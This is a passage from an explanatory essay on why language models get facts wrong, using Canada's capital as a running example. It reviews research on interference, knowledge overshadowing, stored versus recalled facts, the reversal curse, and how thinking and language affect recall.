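Facts that share weights can also affect one another. An associative memory, a very simple model of storage, shows how. It keeps every association in a single matrix:

W = Σ a v uᵀ

Here u is the key, a vector for the city, v is a vector for the country, and a is the strength of the association. The sum runs over all the stored cities. To recall a city's country, we multiply W by the city's key and compare the result with each country's vector. If the keys have length 1 and the countries' vectors are perpendicular, each stored city adds this to the score of its own country:

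strength × overlap between its key and the key of the city in question

A key's overlap with itself is 1. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the question is where Ottawa is.

| Stored association | Strength | Overlap with Ottawa | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–France | 1.0 | 0 | France: 0 |
| Washington–United States | 1.0 | 0.3 | United States: 0.3 |
| Ottawa–Canada | 0.2 | 1 | Canada: 0.2 |

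For Ottawa, the memory scores "United States" at 0.3 and "Canada" at 0.2, so it outputs "United States". It contains the right association, but interference from Washington outweighs it. Paris doesn't overlap with the other two cities, so the memory correctly outputs "France" with a score of 1.0. It is also correct when the input is Washington, because Ottawa adds only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to Canada's score.

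If we add Toronto–Canada with a strength of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 with Ottawa, it contributes another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to Canada. Canada's score is now 0.4, against 0.3 for the wrong answer. The added association corrects the error without changing what the memory stores about Ottawa.

Another mention of Ottawa would repair it too, but would slightly weaken the fact stored for Washington. If we apply one update of the kind described above, with η = 0.5, to the memory without Toronto, Canada's score for Ottawa rises from 0.2 to 0.53 and the United States' score falls from 0.3 to 0.11. Because the keys overlap, the same update lowers the United States' score for Washington from 1.0 to 0.94. This drop is too small to affect the recall of Washington, and the next mention of Washington will make up for it. A weakly stored city has a smaller margin for such losses and goes longer between mentions.

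Zucchet and colleagues found this kind of interference when they taught trained models about new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. The damage was probably in the MLP layers, because the models' attention patterns hardly changed and a toy network with one MLP layer and no attention behaved similarly. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped only partly. The damage should be milder in ordinary training, where old facts keep reappearing, but some facts reappear more often than others.

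We know less about how often interference makes a large model name a neighbour's country. Real models have many layers and can learn to keep keys apart. In the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, a wrong answer was rarely the right answer for a similar subject. We also don't know which cities would be neighbours. Overlap could come from geography, in which case Toronto would help the model place Ottawa in Canada, or from spelling, as Peng and colleagues' mapping of Indianapolis to India suggests.

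### Facts that appear only once

Even a model with a perfect memory may be unable to avoid some errors about very rare facts. Kalai and colleagues argued this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), building on a statistical method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The method uses the share of a sample that occurs only once to estimate how much the sample has missed.

Imagine a text with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The method estimates that the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model trained on the text can't know that person's birthday, and if it guesses among 365 days, it will almost always be wrong. So its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%:

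error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − small corrections

The unavoidable errors concern people the model has never read about. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how many such people there are.

The argument assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so nobody can work one out from the others. It also assumes that the statements are independent draws, and that the questions come up with the same frequencies as in the text. Finally, it assumes a model that has completed only its first stage of training, and whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in that text. This last assumption excludes a model that avoids errors by always replying "I don't know".

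Each assumption can be disputed. Places are less arbitrary than birthdays, since a model can often guess a town's country from its name. Writers copy from existing documents, so statements in different documents are not independent. A finished assistant can also decline to answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on most of Epoch AI's questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are not inevitable for a model that can abstain.

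The real error rate may also be far above the floor. A model that remembered everything after one reading could have an error rate as low as the floor, but in Chang and colleagues' experiment the gain from a single exposure soon began to fade. The floor also doesn't apply to Ottawa, because its country appears in the training text many thousands of times. If a model gets that country wrong, the cause must be how it stored the fact or how it recalls it.

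Zucchet and colleagues' small models gave overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in their training text. Without information about a person, a model should give each answer a probability that matches how common it is overall. The models did this during the plateau, but they began to favour particular wrong answers when they began to learn about the people in the training text. On average, they were still less confident about people outside the training text than about people in it.

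## How can a better-known answer displace the right one?

English text links Ottawa to Canada often enough for any large model to store the fact. But the model can still answer wrongly if another answer has a higher logit. The risk is greater with the reverse prompt, "The capital of Canada is", because Canada has a bigger and more famous city than Ottawa.

In Australia and Turkey, as in Canada, the capital is not the largest city. Sydney is much bigger than Canberra, and Istanbul is much bigger than Ankara. In France, the capital is also the largest city, so a model that names the city it most associates with France gets the right answer even if it ignores the word "capital" in the question. A quiz can therefore distinguish a model that has learned capitals from one that has learned famous cities if it covers Canada, Australia and Turkey, but not if it covers only France, Japan and Egypt.

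Nobody seems to have published how often models confuse these particular pairs, so they are only illustrations. Researchers do expect such confusions. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the instructions for writing wrong multiple-choice options about capitals call for the country's largest other cities and cities that people often mistake for the capital. But one published mix-up, in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), doesn't fit the pattern. Before answering, the model writes that Athens is the capital of Greece, but it then goes back and forth and answers Thessaloniki, a smaller and less famous city.

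### Counting which names appear together

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, open with the example of Canada's capital. In their diagram, "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" only 19 times, so the model answers "Toronto". These counts are hypothetical. (The same two numbers appear later in a real error, where GPT-J said that Tim Mitchell was born in London instead of Detroit.)

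Their measurements cover 41 relations and four models with up to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. For each fact, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and a possible answer. If they always chose the answer with the highest count from a list of answers of the right type, they were correct for about 60% of the facts. GPT-J, the largest of the four models, did no better when restricted to the same lists.

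In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had appeared with the subject more often than the right one. The share was 15% when the right answer appeared in most, but not all, of the documents about the subject, and 85% when it appeared in about 2% of them. Part of this difference is expected, because almost any plausible wrong answer appears more often than a very rare right one. Competition from a more frequent answer can't explain the other 62% of errors.

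Seeing a subject and its answer together many times may also help a model less if the subject appears with many other things. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) divides the number of times the two appear together by the subject's total number of appearances. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together about equally often, models were more accurate when this share was higher. Ottawa could therefore be at a disadvantage even if it appears with Canada very often, since so much text about Canada concerns other places.

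The wording of the question matters too. Jang and colleagues' model of fictional capitals gave the capital 18.7% of the time after "The main city of X is" and 16.4% of the time after "The seat of government for X is", although only "seat of government" means nearly the same as "capital". When the second prompt was reworded to end in "of X is", like the training sentence, the figure rose to 35.9%. The model evidently responded to familiar phrasing as well as to meaning. The fictional countries had no famous second city, but for Canada, a model that doesn't clearly distinguish "main city" from "capital" could easily answer "Toronto" to both.

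### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give a name to errors in which a model uses one part of a question and neglects another. (They are not the team that taught models about Copperton.) If a question contains two conditions, A and B, then A overshadows B when

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

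In our prompt, A is "Canada" and B is "capital". If "Canada" overshadows "capital", the model assigns roughly the probabilities it would if asked for any Canadian city, and "Toronto" ranks first. The same failure would still produce the right answer for France, because Paris is both its capital and its best-known city.

In one example, OLMo-7B named Albert Einstein when asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity. The model used "theoretical physicist" but did not account for "not".

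To study the effect of frequency, they fine-tuned models on invented facts, with one kind of item 10 to 100 times as common as another. They measured a relative error rate, which is how often a model gave the common answer to the rarer question, divided by how often it gave that answer to the question it correctly answers. For example, a model that gives the common answer to 45% of the rarer questions and 90% of the common ones has a relative error rate of 50%. The table shows these rates for questions about where an event happened.

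| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) | 32.6% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this pattern into three formulas for the relative error rate R:

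R = α log(P / P₀)

R = β log(L / L₀)

R = γ log(S / S₀)

P is how many times more common the popular knowledge is. L is the length of the question divided by the length of the words that distinguish it from the popular question. S is the number of weights in the model. The other symbols are constants, and each formula varies one of these three quantities while holding the other two fixed. If every word is one token, "The capital of Canada is" has five tokens, and only "capital" distinguishes it from "The metropolis of Canada is", so L is 5. For "Could you tell me which city is the capital of Canada", L is 11, and the law predicts more errors.

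The formula for popularity can only hold over a limited range, because the rate soon reaches its maximum. In the 2024 experiments on random token sequences, Llama-2-7B's rate was already 100% at a ratio of 100:1.

The researchers fitted the law to models trained from scratch on such random sequences, then used it to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points for a rate of 50%. That is impressive for a law fitted only to random tokens. But the sentences contained invented facts in controlled proportions, and the researchers say that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely, so the law can't predict how often a model will answer "Toronto".

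The claim about model size is the weakest of the three. In the 2024 experiments on random sequences, the average rate for Pythia models rose only from 77.3% to 82.1% as their size grew from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, found that the effect of size changes during training. Their Pythia models went through a stage of giving the common answer to nearly every rare question, and later stopped making this error altogether. Larger models both entered and left this stage sooner.

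Huang and colleagues suggest that the common items account for most of the prediction error at first, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned those, the rare items make up more of the remaining error and receive larger corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the law, because Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence. If Huang and colleagues are right, a large model should have passed this early stage long ago in learning Canada's capital, though perhaps not in learning the capital of a little-known province.

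Huang and colleagues also found that as the model recovered from these errors, attention heads appeared that gave more than a fifth of their attention to the distinguishing words. Some of these heads disappeared when the errors became more common. In our prompt, the distinguishing word would be "capital". The timing fits the idea that the model neglects a condition in the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the heads caused the recovery.

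### A rival in the prompt

In Canada's case, both answers come from the weights. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied a case that is easier to trace because the wrong answer is in the prompt. Its 10,000 prompts looked like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The study used only facts that the smallest GPT-2 completed correctly without the first sentence, so the model had stored "Apple". With the first sentence included, the false answer scored higher than the true one 96% of the time.

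They read the residual stream as logits and found that, in the early layers, the true answer, "Apple", appeared at the "iPhone" token and the false one, "Google", at the "Google" token. Attention then carried both answers to the last position, where their logits rose steadily to around 15 by the final layer. "Google" ended with the higher logit, even though the model had also recalled "Apple".

Two of the 144 attention heads supplied about 70% of the heads' total support for the true answers over the false ones. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than raising the logit of "Apple". When the researchers switched off these two heads, the true answer won 0.65% of the time, down from 4.13%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the true answer won 50% of the time. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised the true answer's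 win rate from 30% to 50%.

This intervention might not help with Canada's capital, because the prompt doesn't contain "Toronto" for a head to attend to. The roles of such heads may also depend on the kind of conflict, as the work on false capitals suggested.

Ortu and colleagues count the true answer, "Apple", as a mistake because the prompt explicitly redefines who developed the iPhone. On that reading, the better-known answer sometimes displaces the requested one. This happened more often in larger models and when the two answers had similar meanings. In the tenth of prompts where the two answers were most similar, Pythia-6.9B gave the better-known one almost 45% of the time.

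### What a head carries from the subject

An attention head can also help a rival answer by outputting a prominent attribute of the subject regardless of the question. Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads did this by promoting "basketball" after a question about Michael Jordan's country. A similar head could promote "Toronto" whenever the prompt mentions Canada, but the logits alone would show only which cities it promotes, not what else its output contains.

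In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) examine the whole output by training a second network to generate inputs that give nearly the same internal vector as the one they want to understand. The vector encodes whatever those inputs have in common. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give almost the same vector, the vector contains the subject's name but little of what each sentence says about him.

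They tested this most thoroughly on small tasks, such as counting letters, where they could check the results with activation patching. On factual recall they report only preliminary results, in which they found abstract knowledge about the subject. A researcher could take a head's output at the end of "The capital of Canada is" and generate inputs that match it. If these included questions about Canada's largest city and its national sport, the head would be carrying information about Canada regardless of the question.

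### Which Ottawa?

In "Ottawa is in", different meanings of the name may compete. Ottawa is also the name of an Indigenous people, more often spelled Odawa. In sports reports it can mean the city's hockey team, and in political reports it can mean the Canadian government. The likely next words are "Canada" for the city, "first place" for the team and "talks" for the government.

Little is known about how models settle on a sense for place names. Only words before "Ottawa" can affect the vector at that position. In "After last night's hockey game, Ottawa is in", early attention layers can add information from "hockey" to that vector and strengthen the team sense. In "Ottawa is in", nothing comes before the name, so the model has to keep several senses available and select one at a later position. Google DeepMind found that early attention layers combine the parts of an athlete's name, which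 is indirect evidence that early layers can also use preceding words to settle the sense of a place name.

One could test this by patching the vector at "Ottawa" from the hockey sentence into "Ottawa is in". If "first place" then became more likely, the vector would already contain the hockey-team sense of "Ottawa".

Overshadowing could occur here too. Given "Ottawa, the town in Kansas, is in the country of", a model might ignore "Kansas" and wrongly answer "Canada", where the more famous Ottawa is. Confusing most other meanings of "Ottawa" would do less harm, because the hockey team and the government are also in Canada.

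### Displaced, or barely stored?

If a model gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, that answer alone doesn't show whether the model has stored the right one. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) points out that guessing from associations is sensible when the training data lacks a fact, such as guessing that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome. "Toronto" could be a guess of this kind.

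Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the word "capital" can separate the two cases. Here are two invented models that both answer "Toronto".

| | Toronto, with "capital" | Toronto, without | Ottawa, with "capital" | Ottawa, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

In model A, the word "capital" makes "Ottawa" four times as likely, so the model links Ottawa to the question even though it ranks Toronto higher. In model B, the word has no effect, as we would expect if the model had learned only that both cities are Canadian.

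The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses such a comparison to correct answers. The method masks words in the question to find the neglected one, then scores each candidate like this:

score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question without the neglected word)

With natural logarithms, model A's scores are log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39 for Ottawa and log(0.50 / 0.60) = −0.18 for Toronto, so the method picks Ottawa. In model B, both cities score zero, so the method recovers nothing. A ratio can also favour a very unlikely word whose probability rises slightly, so the method ignores candidates with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability.

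On the researchers' synthetic test of overshadowing, this method raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2-7B's chat version and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7B. It didn't change the weights, so the models must already have contained what they needed for the additional right answers. Both models still got more than half of the questions wrong. They may have barely stored the facts those questions asked for, or the better-known answer may have been too strong, since the method recovered less as the imbalance grew.

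For real capitals, the test needs a control, because the word "capital" may raise the logits of capitals in general, as Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads do. "Ottawa" would then become more likely even if the model didn't link it to Canada. A researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with "The capital of Australia is". The results are good evidence that the model has stored the right answer only if "capital" raises the logit of "Ottawa" much more after "Canada" than after "Australia".

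Huang, Yan and colleagues also recovered displaced answers by removing connections from a fine-tuned Pythia-410M until only a circuit sensitive to the distinguishing words remained. In their example, the right answer then ranked first. This is weaker evidence because they chose how many connections to remove by measuring how strongly the circuit favoured the right answer over the wrong one.

Researchers who control the training text could add sentences about Toronto while keeping the number of sentences about Ottawa fixed. If the model then names Toronto more often, the added sentences caused the error, but they may have strengthened Toronto as a rival or damaged the stored fact through interference. Comparing the probabilities with and without "capital", before and after the added training, would help to tell which. If "capital" still makes "Ottawa" four times as likely, the link between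 them has probably survived and Toronto has become a stronger rival.

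## Is a failed fact missing, or stored and not reached?

Comparing the probabilities of "Ottawa" and "Toronto" requires a model's internal scores, which users of the largest commercial models can rarely see. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish missing facts from unreachable ones using only a model's answers. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't retrieve.

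Each fact is tested with two prompts. One recreates the text from which the model probably learned the fact, and the other is an ordinary question. If the model gets only the first right, the failure on the second is counted as a recall failure.

### Ten questions for each fact

Their test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the facts, wrote the questions and searched the web to remove questions with several good answers. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money.

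Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model reads the article up to just before "Bobby Paterson", then either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. Four questions test recall without the article. Two of them ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two ask for the band. The bassist questions are direct because they follow the order of the article, and the band questions are reverse. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

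Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. The score for a question ignores vague answers and refusals:

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. They tested recall with and without thinking, which is text a model generates before its final answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

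Every fact then falls into one of five profiles. In direct recall, the model encodes the fact and can answer questions about it without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but can answer only after thinking. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but can't answer either way. In an encoding failure, it doesn't encode the fact and can't answer either way. In inference without encoding, it fails the encoding test but can answer after thinking. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

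| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded only 92%. The share of all facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall without thinking was 26% for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25% to 33%, but its table supports the higher figures. All of these models now have successors.

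When GPT-5 misses one of these facts while answering without thinking, the fact is encoded in nearly nine cases out of ten. For Gemma3-1B, which has only a billion weights, the figure is about one in seven, so most of the facts this small model misses are not encoded.

Larger models seem to recall a greater share of the facts they store. In Calderon and colleagues' table, Gemma3-1B directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and Gemma3-27B recalled 47% of a much larger number. Recall failures still grew as a share of all facts, because the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that making a model larger adds to what it stores without necessarily improving its recall.

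### One success against four

The definitions account for part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question, whatever its type, would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or 66%. This model has no special difficulty with recall, but a third of its facts would seem to be stored but not reached.

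Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the effect is smaller than this. A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it still failed at least one for about 17% of the facts it could supply when given the article. That gap is about half as large as the one under the full definition.

The encoding test may also count too many facts as stored. The article text runs to about 100 words, and a passage about Ottawa that mentions Ontario and Parliament would help a model guess "Canada" even if it had stored no direct link. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that seemed guessable, and the smallest model's 85% failure rate also suggests that the passages don't reveal most answers. But stronger models guess better, so the 95% to 98% figure is probably a little high.

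Wikipedia is also close to a best case for storage, because developers almost certainly train on it, often more than once, and it covers fairly prominent subjects. The Nigerian survey statistics that Afolabi and colleagues asked about may well be missing from models that encode nearly all of WikiProfile.

### Rare facts

Gemini-3-Pro has stored most of the rare facts it was tested on, but it often fails to recall them directly. Calderon and colleagues found this when they tested researchers' earlier view that models do poorly on obscure subjects because they haven't stored the facts. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones,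 a gap of 21 points.

Rarity still matters a great deal for encoding when failure rates are compared. Gemini-3-Pro was 11 times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one it had encoded (36.7% against 15.4%). But encoding failures are now so uncommon in this model that they explain few of its misses. Out of 100 rare facts, it would fail to encode about 5 and fail to recall about 35 others.

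I also hesitate to treat "encoded" as all or nothing. Suppose that after a bare question, "Canada" has a logit of 2.0 and "America" 2.5, and that adding the article's text would raise "Canada" by 1.5 and "America" by 0.2. The model gets the answer right with the article and wrong without it, so the test records a recall failure. But we could just as well describe the fact as weakly stored. We would expect rare facts especially to need such help, because training reinforces them less often.

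### Right answers that a model never gives

Evidence from inside models also suggests that they store more than their answers reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to a question:

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

For the capital of Canada, the right answers might be "Ottawa" and "the city of Ottawa", and the wrong ones "Toronto" and "Montreal", which makes four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the ranking is "Ottawa", "Toronto", "the city of Ottawa", "Montreal", three of the four pairs are in the right order, so K is 0.75.

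The researchers compared external scores with an internal score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, trained on separate questions, that uses the model's vectors for a question and a candidate answer to predict whether the answer is right. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, the researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

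They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score did better in all three, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, and they don't know why.

The researchers also had the model generate 1,000 answers to each question. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. When they added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of the questions. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one attempt. Trying again would be almost useless for these questions, even though the vectors contain enough information to pick the right answer once someone supplies it.

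That condition matters because the probe only has to recognise an answer. It also learned to read correctness from the vectors using some 2,000 labelled questions, and the model may have no component that does the same. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge may be ordinary encoded knowledge that the model would produce with a better prompt. The two teams used different facts and models, so their results can't settle whether this is right.

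### Recognising before recalling

A model can often confirm a fact it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this generation–verification gap develops during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They then trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences and tested them as training went on. The generation test asked an open question. The verification test asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and its score gave equal weight to accepting true answers and rejecting false ones.

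All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At one stage, a model could tell the true cure from a false one well above chance but could almost never name the cure. Further training usually closed this gap, though it persisted throughout training in one small model, Phi-4 Mini.

The gap reappeared when training moved on to unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them fell slowly and then levelled off. A fact that a model can no longer state may therefore have left a usable trace. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the answer in the training sentences, and the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

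Davidson and colleagues also looked for the gap in larger commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They couldn't control what these models had trained on, so they used facts that the web covers to different degrees: stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor verify the least-covered facts. With more coverage they could verify them, and with more still they could do both. Web coverage is only a rough estimate of how often the models saw a fact in training, but the order matches the one in the controlled experiment.

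A model may be able to verify a fact without having stored all of it. It can reject "Ottawa is in Norway" if it has learned only that Ottawa isn't in Europe, but to name the country it has to pick one of about 195. Partial knowledge can therefore be enough for verification but not for recall, which may be why the ability to verify a fact appears earlier and lasts longer than the ability to recall it.

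### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, documented an extreme case of a fact that a model can recall in only one direction. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the sentences about any one celebrity, the name always came first or always came last. When the prompt reversed the order, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

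Next-token training makes this less surprising. From the sentence above, a model learns to produce the film's title after the director's name, but not her name after the title. In terms of subject enrichment, training adds the film to the vector for "Daphne Barrington" but nothing to the vector for "A Journey Through Time".

Early remedies therefore changed the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides, got about 80% on one reversed task, while Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so "New Delhi is the capital of India" would also appear as "India of capital the is New Delhi". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary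 models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are too rare to appear in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues think the problem is mainly recall. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. But in multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that if the models had no link from the bassist to the band, they should have trouble with the reverse question in any format.

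But a multiple-choice question gives the model another way to find the answer. If the options are "Love and Money", "Friends Again" and two other bands, the model can recall each band's bassist and compare the names with the one in the question. This requires only the forward link, from band to bassist. The result therefore shows that the weights contain enough information to answer the multiple-choice question, but the model may still fail the open question because the link from bassist to band is missing.

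### How thinking helps with a one-step fact

In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but didn't know directly. For GPT-5 it was 64%. Thinking is more obviously useful for a question that takes several steps, such as finding the state that contains Dallas and then its capital, than for "Which country is Ottawa in?", where there is nothing to work out.

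Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make answers more varied, so a right one turns up more often by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model reach a fact it has stored.

Luck can't explain the results for the models trained to think, because they gave the right answer more consistently across their eight attempts. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, instead got more questions right at least once but fewer right nearly every time. As for inference, thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded. This favours the third explanation, but a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

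In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking could make a stored fact easier to reach. They used two Gemini-2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being right, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Testing at a high k therefore distinguishes answers that are merely unlikely from those the model practically never gives.

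Thinking raised pass@k at every k up to 100, often by more at higher values. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. So thinking made some answers available that the models almost never gave without it. The gains were no larger on questions that Haas and colleagues had labelled complex than on simple ones, but fewer than 100 questions were complex, too few for a firm comparison.

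To test whether the extra computation helps by itself, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original text. Accuracy on single answers still rose, from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into thinking mode. The model runs all its layers for each added token, and it can apparently use this computation to process the question further. But filler never helped as much as real thinking, and on SimpleQA Verified, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

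The rest of the gain seems to come from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then put the remaining facts in the prompt and switched thinking off. This short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. They call the effect factual priming. For Ottawa, a model might write that the city lies on a river opposite Gatineau and has a parliament, and each statement could make "Canada" more likely.

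A transformer's design suggests why writing the facts down would help. If a late layer retrieves "Ontario", the early layers at later positions can't read it, because attention passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. Once the model has written "Ontario" as a token, the word enters at the first layer, and the early MLP layers can look up what the model has stored about it. Filler text can't do this, because its tokens are the same whatever the model has retrieved.

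Thinking could also help models get around the reversal curse. Gekhman and colleagues found that models often list candidate answers while thinking. A model that lists several bands can then check the bassist of each, much as it could in a multiple-choice question. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped GPT-5 by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, cutting the gap between them from 9 points to 2. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking also narrowed the recall gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5.

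The model may prime itself with false statements in its thinking. Gekhman and colleagues checked the intermediate facts with a model that could search the web. When the thinking contained an invented fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. The difficulty of the question may explain part of this, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the details and the answer wrong. They also simulated choosing answers whose thinking contained no invented facts, which improved accuracy.

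Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to think step by step improved recall in models that already reason by default, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions also improved their recall.

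### The same fact in another language

A model that can name Thailand's main religion in English may fail when the question is in Japanese. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of failure in Llama-3.2-3B, using 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. After each layer, they decoded the vector at the last position as if that layer were the final one. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually became the top prediction around layer 21, and the Japanese answer replaced it only in the last few layers. The model seems to recall the fact in a largely English form and then translate it.

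Recall can fail at two points. The model got 78.7% of the prompts wrong. In 21.7% of these errors, the right answer appeared in English partway through the model's computation, but the model didn't convert it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first.

The first group contains clear recall failures, and the model wasn't simply bad at translation, since it translated 56.1% of the same answers correctly when asked. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's vectors during translation and during factual recall, then added it at layer 21 while the model was recalling facts. The share of correct English answers that the model converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

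The evidence is weaker for the second group. Lu and colleagues found that information about the relation, such as "religion", reached the last position less often in other languages than in English. They took an average vector from prompts with five worked examples and added it in an early layer. This made the English answer appear more often, so the model had stored at least some of the facts it had missed. But a model with 3 billion weights has probably not stored many of the others in any language. The two interventions together raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, although putting five examples in the prompt worked better than adding the vector. These results come from one small model and ten relations.

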